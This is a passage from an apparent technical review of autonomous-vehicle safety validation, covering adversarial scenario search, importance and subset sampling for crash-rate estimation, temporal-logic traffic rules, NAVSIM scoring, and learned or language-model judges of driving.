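| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
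| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

The table leaves out 1,000 training runs for each of the two search methods. Even counting those, both methods found collisions in fewer runs than random sampling used, and random sampling found none.

The 94.6 percent does not measure the truck's safety. By the zero-event formula, 2,000 random runs without a collision put the failure probability below about 0.15 percent under the same assumed errors. The agent had learned a pattern of errors that the planner could hardly ever handle, but that pattern was far less likely than the errors from diffusion-based sampling, even though the agent was rewarded for choosing likely ones. Adaptive stress testing exposes weaknesses quickly, but engineers still have to check how likely the failures are.

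Adversarial reinforcement learning gives the agent control of other road users. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) demonstrates this with the eight vehicles closest to the automated car. Each vehicle chose among 33 actions ten times a second, and the agent earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Crashes were so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers therefore removed the 99.3 percent of time steps in which the other vehicles' actions made little difference to the risk. The agent then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles together surrounded the car.

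### Crashes that tell engineers little

Human drivers rarely cooperate to trap another car, so that crash is weak evidence of the risk on the road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists other signs of an unrealistic attacker: constant aggression, no emergency response when a crash is imminent, or movements that no vehicle could make. The paper proposes looking up real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers.

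Other researchers restrict the attack. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) allows at most two attackers at a time. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) starts from a learned model of ordinary traffic and scores the results for both realism and danger. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects cases from a large study of everyday driving instead of inventing attackers. Its selection method aims for both typical and high-risk situations.

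All these restrictions can exclude real dangers. People may behave around a robotaxi in ways that no crash record contains, for example by testing whether it will stop for them. Someone also has to decide how much realism to require, and a stricter requirement reduces the number of failures the program can find.

A realistic attack can still produce a crash that no driver could have avoided. Of the nine collisions that Warner and colleagues found with diffusion-based sampling, four would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck could not do, so they counted only the other five as planner failures. But whether a collision counts as unavoidable depends on the moment at which the required braking is assessed. On average, it passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier. A more cautious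 planner might have avoided some of the four by slowing down sooner.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions, applies a generous definition. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least five metres of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+1.5\ \text{metres},\qquad a=6.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

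At 30 mph the formula gives about 15 metres, but it leaves out reaction time, and a car that takes half a second to react needs almost 7 metres more. By this definition, about 40 percent of collisions involving the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot were avoidable, compared with 84 percent for TransFuser, a learned controller. The TransFuser result comes from an exploratory test, and both figures are probably too high because of the definition used.

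Searches also return many versions of the same failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a case in which only four of 52 scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that were irrelevant to the car's driving. Counting all 52 as separate failures would mislead anyone planning repairs.

Adaptive stress testing is especially prone to repetition because its agent gains little from trying other attacks once it has found a reliable one. Warner and colleagues reduced 300 of its failures to a few typical patterns of error and grouped them into three types, so engineers can study three problems instead of 300 runs. When they replayed the typical patterns, the collisions recurred in every scenario they tried. But grouping can't reveal a type of failure that the search never found. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures but used more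 than 20 times as much computation per collision.

### What searches reveal about learned planners

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Drafted by Large Language Models* (2026) gives some of the clearest results for learned planners. A language model drafts a formal description of an attack, and a program turns it into changes to an existing scenario. The tests compare how often each planner fails in the original and changed versions, and count only scenarios in which a standard braking response prevents the collision.

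Two learned planners, Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner, failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the changed scenarios. In almost all the additional failures, the planner was at fault for a collision with the attacker. In one group of scenarios, Flow Planner failed in 58 percent of the changed versions and 9 percent of the originals, and every failure was a collision with an attacker that braked. Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose from 2 to 15 percent in the same group. The comparison with the originals is strong evidence of a specific weakness that developers can repair, but it doesn't show how often such braking occurs in traffic.

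Developers can also train a planner on the failures. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generates crash scenes aimed at a particular end-to-end system, using a simpler model that imitates the system's planner. After training on these scenes, the closed-loop collision rate on a separate test fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent for the SparseDrive system and from 37.5 to 19.2 percent for DiffusionDrive. Training on scenes with an attacker aimed at no particular planner reduced SparseDrive's rate only to 19.1 percent and did not help DiffusionDrive.

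Targeting the planner may not explain the whole difference, because the system also learned from the untargeted scenes to follow the recorded path, which did not react to the attacker. Either way, developers need to keep some generated scenarios out of training. Otherwise, a later search of the same kind may only confirm that the planner has learned to handle those attacks.

### From crashes to a crash rate

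It is easy to turn a search result into a false probability, as Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) do in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*. They trained an agent to control a pedestrian and make a car with a simple collision-avoidance system break a safe-distance rule. The car passed 7,277 of 10,000 runs, and they reported a 72 percent probability that the system met its specification.

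That figure comes from the mixture of random and deliberately dangerous runs that the agent produced while learning. A better agent would lower it without any change to the car. The pedestrian could also move at up to 10 metres per second, close to a sprinter's top speed. To estimate a real probability, the researchers would have needed to know how often pedestrians behave in each of these ways and weight every run accordingly.

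Importance sampling does this weighting. Let $x$ now stand for everything that happens in a run, $P(x)$ for its probability in ordinary traffic, and $I(x)$ for 1 if the planner crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability per run is $p=\sum_x I(x)P(x)$. With plain sampling, the program draws $n$ runs from ordinary traffic and divides the number of crashes by $n$. The relative error of this estimate is

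$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating the probability $p$ of a crash in a simulated run with an error of 10 percent requires about 100 crashes. If $p$ is one in a million, that takes $10^8$ runs, or about 32 years of simulated driving at ten seconds per run.

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution $q$, the proposal, in which crashes are more common. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

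$$p=\sum_x I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,W(x_i),\qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

The weight $W$ is small for a crash that the proposal made much more common than it is in traffic.

Suppose the planner crashes once in 100 runs under the proposal, and all the crashes have the same weight. This weight must be $10^{-4}$, because $0.01\times10^{-4}=10^{-6}$. About $10^4$ runs then produce the 100 crashes needed for a 10 percent error. These runs take a little over a day of simulated driving instead of 32 years.

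Unequal weights reduce the saving. If 99 crashes each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, that one crash supplies half the estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 4, so the 100 crashes give about the same precision as four equally weighted ones, a relative error of about 50 percent.

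### Subset simulation

Designing a good proposal requires knowing roughly where the crashes are. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events, notes that this knowledge is specific to each field. Subset simulation avoids the need for it by approaching the crashes in stages. It uses the margin from falsification and splits the crash probability into factors:

$$p=P(m\le m_1)\times P(m\le m_2\mid m\le m_1)\times\dots\times P(m=0\mid m\le m_{k-1})$$

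The program runs a set of ordinary cut-ins and finds the distance $m_1$ that separates the closest tenth from the rest. It makes small random changes to that tenth and keeps the new cut-ins that stay below $m_1$, while preserving the proportions in which such cut-ins occur in traffic. It then uses the closest tenth of the new set to find $m_2$, and repeats the process until the cars collide.

Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six stages, each with a probability of one tenth. If all the runs were independent, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10 percent. That is about three times as many runs as in the importance sampling example, but about 3,000 times fewer than with plain sampling. In practice the program needs more runs, because cut-ins derived from the same starting point resemble each other. *Efficient rare event estimation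 for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few runs per stage can make the estimate very inaccurate.

The method also depends on the margin shrinking gradually before a crash. If a planner sometimes accelerates for no visible reason with 40 metres to spare, the early stages may discard the scenarios that lead to this failure. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use subset simulation and similar methods, but see scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

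### The Feng study and what followed

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing ordinary traffic only at a few selected moments could greatly reduce the miles needed for an estimate. The 2023 study in *Nature* used reinforcement learning to choose those moments.

In the simulation, other vehicles normally behave like the human drivers in large recordings from Michigan. At each dangerous moment, a program identifies the vehicle that matters most and a manoeuvre that would threaten the automated car. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre. If a human driver would cut in at this moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises this to once in ten, the cut-in gets a weight of one thousandth, the ratio of the two probabilities. The program multiplies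 these ratios over the whole run to get the run's weight.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the raw crash rate in this traffic was $3.21\times10^{-3}$ per test, compared with $1.58\times10^{-7}$ in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed within the precision of the experiment, including on the types and severity of crashes. To estimate the rate to within 30 percent, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Those 91,000 tests would contain around 290 crashes, but 30 equally weighted crashes would give the same precision, so the uneven weights raised the number of tests needed about tenfold.

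Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks with simulated traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The study's largest claimed speed-up, a factor of about 100,000, comes from these experiments.

In the track study, the researchers simplified the traffic models because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The car received the positions of other vehicles by radio, so the tests did not cover perception. Its planner was conventional, and the traffic contained one attacker at a time. The scenarios varied the road and other vehicles but not conditions such as weather. These limits make the study weak evidence about the safety of a learned planner, but it is still good evidence that importance sampling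 can work over complete drives.

Members of the same group have since developed the method into an independent safety assessment with separate tests for the two aims. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one test of basic skills in set scenarios and another that estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic. The skills test sorts scenarios by how hard the car has to brake compared with human drivers in similar situations, and leaves out those that need harder braking than any recorded driver managed.

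In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source driving software in the Feng study. It passed 6 of 14 skills. It failed the unprotected left turn with a collision rate of 2.56 percent, which matches seven collisions in 91 cases run three times each. In most of these runs it had waited very cautiously before turning.

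The estimated crash rate was $3.01\times10^{-3}$ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues also checked the traffic model against Michigan's crash records. Its simulated human drivers crashed $2.93\times10^{-6}$ times per mile, compared with $3.00\times10^{-6}$ in the records. This check is valuable, but it can't show that the simulated drivers react realistically to an automated car. The tests also exposed a previously unknown fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the software's developers fixed it after receiving the report.

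Autoware is a modular system, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems. Their method doesn't need access to the software's internals, so testers could also apply it to a learned planner. The results above for Flow Planner, SparseDrive and similar systems are failure rates in selected scenarios, not crashes per mile.

### A low rate with a narrow error bar

The most dangerous error in importance sampling is to use a proposal distribution that misses a type of failure. Suppose a planner's crash probability is one in a million, of which $2\times10^{-7}$ comes from cars that cut in and $8\times10^{-7}$ from motorcycles that pass between lanes. If the proposal makes cut-ins more dangerous but never includes these motorcycles, 10,000 runs might contain 100 crashes, each with a weight of $2\times10^{-5}$. The estimated rate would be $2\times10^{-7}$, give or take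 10 percent. The true rate is five times as high, but nothing in the result would show that the estimate is too low.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. But if the chance of a motorcycle crash is tiny, almost every set of 10,000 runs will contain none and produce an estimate that is too low, while a very rare set will contain one with an enormous weight.

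Training the proposal can cause this error. When Feng and colleagues trained the network only on traffic that it controlled, the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. If the network stops using a manoeuvre, it gets no data on the crashes that manoeuvre causes, and it can even learn to avoid crashes that are hard to estimate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, which used the dangerous manoeuvre 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like ordinary traffic.

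As a further safeguard, engineers can draw some of the final runs from ordinary traffic. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much a single run can distort the estimate but doesn't remove the distortion. Among 10,000 runs, one motorcycle crash with a weight of 10 would add one in 1,000 to the estimate, a thousand times the true rate. Such a crash would at least alert engineers to the missing type. But if 1,000 ordinary runs produce no new type of crash, engineers can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that such crashes occur in fewer than 3 in 1,000 runs. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about three million ordinary runs. A thousand simulators running in real time would take about eight hours, and developers would have to repeat the runs after each update that could introduce new failures. Detailed camera and lidar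 simulation would make this much more expensive.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides error bounds that hold for a limited number of runs and a way to check how much of the failure region the samples cover. Engineers can also use several falsification methods to look for different types of crash before they build the proposal distribution. A varied set of failures improves that distribution, so searching for failures also helps to estimate their rate, although it can't prove that the set is complete.

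Even a perfect proposal gives the wrong answer if the model of ordinary traffic is wrong, because every weight contains $P(x)$. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two assumptions about how often drivers depart from their usual behaviour. A Gaussian distribution, which makes extreme behaviour very rare, gave a simulated crash rate that was significantly too low. A distribution that allows more extreme behaviour gave a rate of $3.1\times10^{-6}$, which did not differ significantly from the real-world baseline. More simulation would have made the Gaussian estimate more precise but not more accurate. Correcting it requires records of rare human behaviour, which researchers can collect only by observing a great deal of ordinary driving.

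## Automated judging of driving behaviour

Millions of simulated tests are too many for any team of reviewers to watch, so a program has to judge them. Collisions are easy to detect, but a planner can follow too closely, run a red light or force another driver to brake without hitting anything. Engineers can turn traffic rules into conditions that a program checks, combine several measurements into a score, or train a model to judge driving as people would.

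### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that engineers can state rules about a whole run instead of a single moment. A rule that a car must stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(g(t)\ge 2\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $g(t)$ is the gap in seconds at time $t$.

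A variant called signal temporal logic also measures how clearly a run keeps or breaks the rule. Suppose a program reads the gap once a second and gets 2.6, 2.1, 1.8 and 2.4 seconds. It subtracts the required two seconds from each reading and, because the rule must always hold, keeps the smallest result:

$$\min(0.6,\;0.1,\;-0.2,\;0.4)=-0.2$$

The negative margin means the car broke the rule by 0.2 seconds at the worst moment. A falsification program can try to reduce this same margin.

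But if another car cut in just before the third reading, the planner didn't cause the 1.8-second gap and had no time to widen it, so the run fails because of another driver's action. A fairer rule accepts a short gap after a cut-in if the car eventually gets back to two seconds within a set period, for example three seconds. For "eventually", the program keeps the largest margin in the period instead of the smallest. The third reading then counts as $\max(-0.2,\,0.4)=0.4$, and the margin for the whole run becomes 0.1, which is a pass.

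The exception requires someone to define a cut-in precisely enough for a program to recognise one, and to choose the three-second figure. The revised rule would also pass a planner that partly caused the problem by accelerating while the other car was moving over. If engineers combine several rules, they need a common scale for the margins, because being 0.2 seconds too close and being 0.2 metres over a line are not equally serious.

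Traffic law leaves many details open. German law requires drivers to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead that is generally large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking driving decisions made by a language model, checks this by comparing the actual distance with a safe distance calculated from both vehicles' speeds and the reaction time. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, which programmers have to spell out.

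*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules in the literature. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites formal rules for motorways and intersections, a study of exceptions to traffic rules, and a program that uses a language model to translate rules into temporal logic.

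Once a rule is written in temporal logic, checking it takes little work. *Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (2021) used a standard tool to check vehicle paths from a traffic simulator for speeding, unsafe braking and unsafe following. Engineers can also use temporal logic to find dangerous situations instead of rule violations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes disturbances such as cut-ins, mostly with the operators "eventually" and "until", because a disturbance only has to happen at some point in a run.

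### How much distance is safe

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives a precise definition of a safe following distance. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes less hard. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\tau$ the response time, $a$ the rear car's acceleration during that time, and $b_r$ and $b_f$ the braking of the two cars. The safe distance is

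$$d_{\min}=\max\!\left(0,\;v_r\tau+\tfrac12a\tau^2+\frac{(v_r+a\tau)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third term is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear and front cars brake at 4 and 8 m/s². Then

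$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx40.4\text{ metres}$$

At 20 m/s this is almost exactly a two-second gap, but the agreement depends on the chosen values. The required gap falls to 22 metres if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², and rises to 56.5 metres if its response takes a full second. A developer can turn a failed run into a pass by assuming better brakes, so an assessor should ask where the values came from.

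When a driver cuts in too closely, RSS holds that driver responsible for the short distance but still requires the car behind to react. In one example, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² or more after half a second, until the distance is safe again. Judging this response is better than setting a fixed recovery time because it tests what the planner could control.

The worst-case assumptions make RSS strict. In the cut-in from the simulation example, the automated car was travelling at 30 m/s, only 15 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s, but the two did not collide. If both cars can brake at 6 m/s² and the other values stay the same, RSS requires 62 metres. The run therefore passes a collision check but fails a distance check, even though the planner may have responded as well as it could.

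### When rules conflict

No path satisfies every rule when a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. One solution is to rank the rules, as in this illustrative example:

| Rule, most important first | Pass closely, within the lane | Pass widely, across the line | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit nobody | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Leave the cyclist 1.5 metres | Broken | Kept | Kept |
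| Do not cross a solid line | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Avoid a long delay | Kept | Kept | Broken |

To compare two paths, a program finds the most important rule that only one of them breaks, and prefers the path that keeps it. If a car is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid line, the rules might be, in order of importance, to leave the cyclist enough room, to stay on the correct side of the line and to avoid delay. Passing closely then loses to both alternatives because it breaks the first rule, and staying behind beats passing widely because passing widely crosses the line. If delay ranked above the solid line, passing widely would win. Ranking makes this choice visible and stops many minor advantages from outweighing a danger. However, it works badly without thresholds, because if more room for the cyclist were always better, one extra centimetre would justify any delay.

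Weights allow trade-offs, but the results can be surprising. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic and a speed limit of 30 km/h. They scored four paths from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to respect the line, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants room and dislikes having a car close behind. With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind the cyclist ranked last, but other weights put different paths first.

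Few cyclists would agree with that result. One likely cause is that Suryana and colleagues average each score over the whole path, so a brief close pass has little effect, while a long wait keeps lowering the score. An "always" rule would have scored the path by its worst moment instead.

### Comparing two decisions

Engineers can use a metamorphic test when they don't know which decision is right but do know how two decisions should relate. The test runs the planner on one scenario, changes a single detail, runs it again and compares the results. If the oncoming car at a left turn changes from white to blue, the decision should stay the same. If the car starts 50 metres away instead of 60, at the same speed, a planner that waited at 60 metres should still wait. A program can detect a planner that turns at 50 metres after waiting at 60, without knowing the smallest acceptable gap.

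The relation needs careful wording because a closer car clears the junction sooner, so the planner may rightly complete its turn earlier, after that car has passed. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes. For example, a planner that never detects motorcycles will pass a test that changes their colour, because it behaves the same either way.

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to test 23 public end-to-end models. It kept the sensor data and the car's recent movements unchanged, gave each model a different route command and compared the model's paths under the two commands. The correct response depended on the scene. If the car could reach the new route within two seconds, the car should take it. If the turn was still 4.5 to 8 seconds away, the car should carry on for now. If the road didn't exist, or the car had already committed to another one, the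 car should not follow the command.

When the new route was available immediately, the best model succeeded in 22.46 percent of cases and the average was 10 percent. To succeed, a model had to choose correctly under both commands, stay within the permitted road area and pass several safety checks. About 45 percent of the paths were right for the new command, but only 19 percent stayed within the permitted area, so many of the failures came from how the models drove the turn. The models did much better when they had to postpone or ignore the command, averaging 57 percent. A model that ignores all new commands would do well in those scenes, so both kinds of scene need testing.

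### Turning a path into a score

Developers often want one number for comparing planners. The paper *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, which scores a planner's path for the next four seconds. A program moves a simulated car along the path while the other road users move as they did in the recording. It then calculates the PDM Score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

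$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. EP measures progress compared with what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the time to collision ever gets too short, and C measures comfort. A smooth, safe path with 80 percent of the possible progress scores $(4+5+2)/12\approx0.92$. If the car gets too close to another car, the score falls to 0.5, and if it hits that car, the score falls to 0.

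*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) stresses that the program multiplies the terms for each scene before it averages over the scenes. If a planner hits another road user and leaves the road in the same half of the scenes, and is perfect in the rest, its average score is 0.5. Averaging the collision and road-departure terms separately and then multiplying the averages would give 0.25.

NAVSIM's choice of scenes favours its scoring program. Its developers removed easy scenes, in which a car that kept its speed and direction scored more than 0.8. They also removed scenes in which the recorded human driver scored less than 0.8, because these often contained errors in the data. The second filter is sensible for a competition, but it also removes scenes where a competent driver had a good reason to break one of the program's rules. Those scenes would best show how well the program judges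 driving.

Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on the remaining NAVSIM scenes. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a model called ChainFlow-VLA scored 95.21. But it succeeded in only about 21 percent of the cases in which a new route was immediately available, so its NAVSIM score is poor evidence that it drives better than people.

The Extended PDM Score (EPDMS), used in NAVSIM's second version, adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also no longer penalises a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. This excuses a planner that crosses a line to get round a parked lorry, as the human did, but it could also excuse one that crosses the line for no reason a few seconds later. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the new version also adds a second stage with synthetic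 sensor data, to come closer to a closed-loop test.

Scoring programs, like planners, can contain errors. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports separate results from before and after a fix to the second version of its scoring program. Engineers therefore need to record which versions of the scoring program and the planner they used.

### Do high scores predict good closed-loop driving?

*NAVSIM* compared its PDM Score with closed-loop scores for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in 396 scenarios. For every type of planner, the PDM Score predicted the closed-loop score better than a measure based on distance from the recorded path. This is weaker evidence than the number of planners suggests, because the PDM Score reimplements that closed-loop score. *NAVSIM* also warns that a planner with a high PDM Score can still do badly in closed-loop driving, where errors accumulate and other road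 users react.

Predicting results on a different benchmark is a harder test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. It uses rank correlation to measure how well each NAVSIM figure predicts the closed-loop ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

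| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with the closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Whole PDM Score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |
| Distance from the recorded path | −0.36 |

The last row covers seven methods scored under a different protocol. A smaller distance is better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. A correlation of −0.36 in so small a sample is consistent with no relation. The PDM Score is the better measure.

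The PDM Score is much better at separating weak methods from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones. For the five methods with the highest PDM Scores, the published figures give a rank correlation of only 0.6 with closed-loop results. SafeDrive was the best of all eight methods at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they also state that the protocol used for these results does not count slow driving in the main score, so the explanation is uncertain.

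All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, which leaves little difference to rank them by. The low figure for collisions therefore does not mean that avoiding them is unimportant. The methods also used different sensors and training data, and a single model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs.

A closed-loop score also depends on human choices. On Bench2Drive, a collision with a vehicle multiplies the score for a route by 0.60. Under the stricter of its two protocols, each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70, so two of them lower the score more than one such collision ($0.7^2=0.49$). A planner can therefore improve its score by taking more risks. Accurate predictions of this score help in choosing which planners to test further, but they are not predictions of crashes on the road.

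### Learned critics

Instead of writing a formula, developers can train a model, called a critic, to score driving. One common method uses pairs of paths. People choose the better path in each pair, and training adjusts the critic's scores $r$ so that the probability of preferring path A over path B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If driving behaviour A scores one point more than behaviour B, the critic predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. A critic can learn preferences that nobody has written down, such as when creeping forward at a junction becomes rude. But it also learns the raters' habits and mistakes, and its scores are unreliable for driving unlike anything in its training data.

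Many planners include a critic, which predicts a score for each of several possible paths, and the planner follows the path with the highest score. The winner of NAVSIM's 2024 competition worked this way and learned to predict the benchmark's own measurements. A planner trained to find paths that its critic scores highly will also find some that the critic scores too highly, so developers need a separate judge for the final test.

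More accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) reports that a model's error in predicting the components of the PDM Score fell from 0.705 to 0.530, but the average score of the paths it chose also fell slightly, from 0.963 to 0.961. New predictions affect the driving only when they change which path ranks first. If they change the chosen path in 5 percent of scenes, and the new choices score 0.04 lower on average, the overall score falls by 0.002, however much more accurate the other predictions become.

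Wu also shows how easily developers can mistake luck for progress. One change raised the score by 0.009 on the first 512 scenes, which looked statistically significant, but there was no evidence of improvement on 2,048 scenes or on the full set. None of 432 configurations consistently improved the results. The study covers one planner on one benchmark, but anyone who tests hundreds of versions against the same judge faces this problem.

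In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo describes three parts of its development process: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the driving and identifies what to improve. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo published this account as it tried to build public trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

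All three parts build on the same AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as an advantage, and what the company learns in one part can indeed improve the others. But the shared model could also give them the same blind spots. If it doesn't recognise the extended stop arm of a school bus, the Driver may pass the bus and the Critic may not flag the error. How much this matters depends on what else each part has learned and on the company's other checks. To assess this risk, an outsider would need to know how often the Critic misses driving that independent reviewers consider unsafe, especially when the Driver was also wrong.

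### Language models as judges

A vision-language model, which can process images and text, may be able to use its general training to judge situations for which nobody has written a rule, such as a police officer directing traffic. Developers can also prompt it to explain its judgements, whereas a numerical score gives no reasons.

*DriveCritic* (2025) studied where EPDMS, a fixed formula, differs from experts' preferences, and trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two paths in ambiguous scenes. *DriveJudge* (2026) combines the two approaches, using a model that can run rule-based checks and then interpret the results in context. In one example, EPDMS heavily penalised a manoeuvre that the DriveJudge model rated as justified and gave full marks. On a test of how well each method matched people's choices between paths, EPDMS scored 56.5, DriveCritic 76.3, and DriveJudge higher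 than both. EPDMS was hardly better than chance on these cases, since random choices between two paths would presumably score about 50.

This is good evidence that context matters, but agreeing with people about which path is better doesn't show that either path is safe. Waymo (2026) reports that vision-language models are good at high-level reasoning but lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own and are too slow for real-time control. Slowness matters little for a judge that works after the run, but poor spatial awareness is a serious problem when two metres separate a pass from a crash. It therefore makes sense to leave measurements to ordinary programs, as DriveJudge does.

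Language models can also invent evidence. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model hallucinated more when explaining driving decisions if it was shown the path the human driver had taken. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 50 percent of its explanations with the path and 29 percent without it. In one case the model justified a turn with a mandatory-turn sign that was not in the scene.

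The order of the information also affected choices. A small model correctly picked the recorded path from a set of candidates 28.1 percent of the time when it received the candidates from the start, and 56.6 percent when it had to choose a manoeuvre before receiving them. Huang and colleagues count only the candidate closest to the recorded path as correct, so some choices counted as wrong may have been safe. Still, the experiments suggest that a model, like a human rater, should assess the situation before it is given what happened.

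A written explanation makes a verdict easier to check, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Huang and colleagues used a second model to grade explanations against a list of criteria, without giving it the images. This makes grading faster, but the grader can't detect when the list mentions a sign that doesn't exist.

### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on an automated judge, engineers can have people judge a sample of the same runs. Li and colleagues did this for PlanContext after they had fixed its rules. Three reviewers with a background in autonomous driving independently inspected 500 test cases and the results of all 23 models on them, 11,500 evaluations in total, without seeing the program's verdicts. They then discussed their judgements and agreed on final answers, which differed from the program's in about 0.7 percent of the evaluations. They also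 found that the program had miscategorised three of the 500 cases.

Blind review is the right method, and the disagreement rate of 0.7 percent, or about 80 evaluations, is low. But only 334 of the benchmark's 9,561 cases involve a new route that the car can take immediately, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 17 of them, or roughly 400 evaluations. If all 80 disagreements were in this group, the program would be wrong in a fifth of its evaluations there. That is unlikely, but the overall rate can't rule it out, and this group produced the benchmark's most striking result. Reporting the disagreements by category, and by whether the program's verdict was pass or fail, would show whether they are concentrated there.

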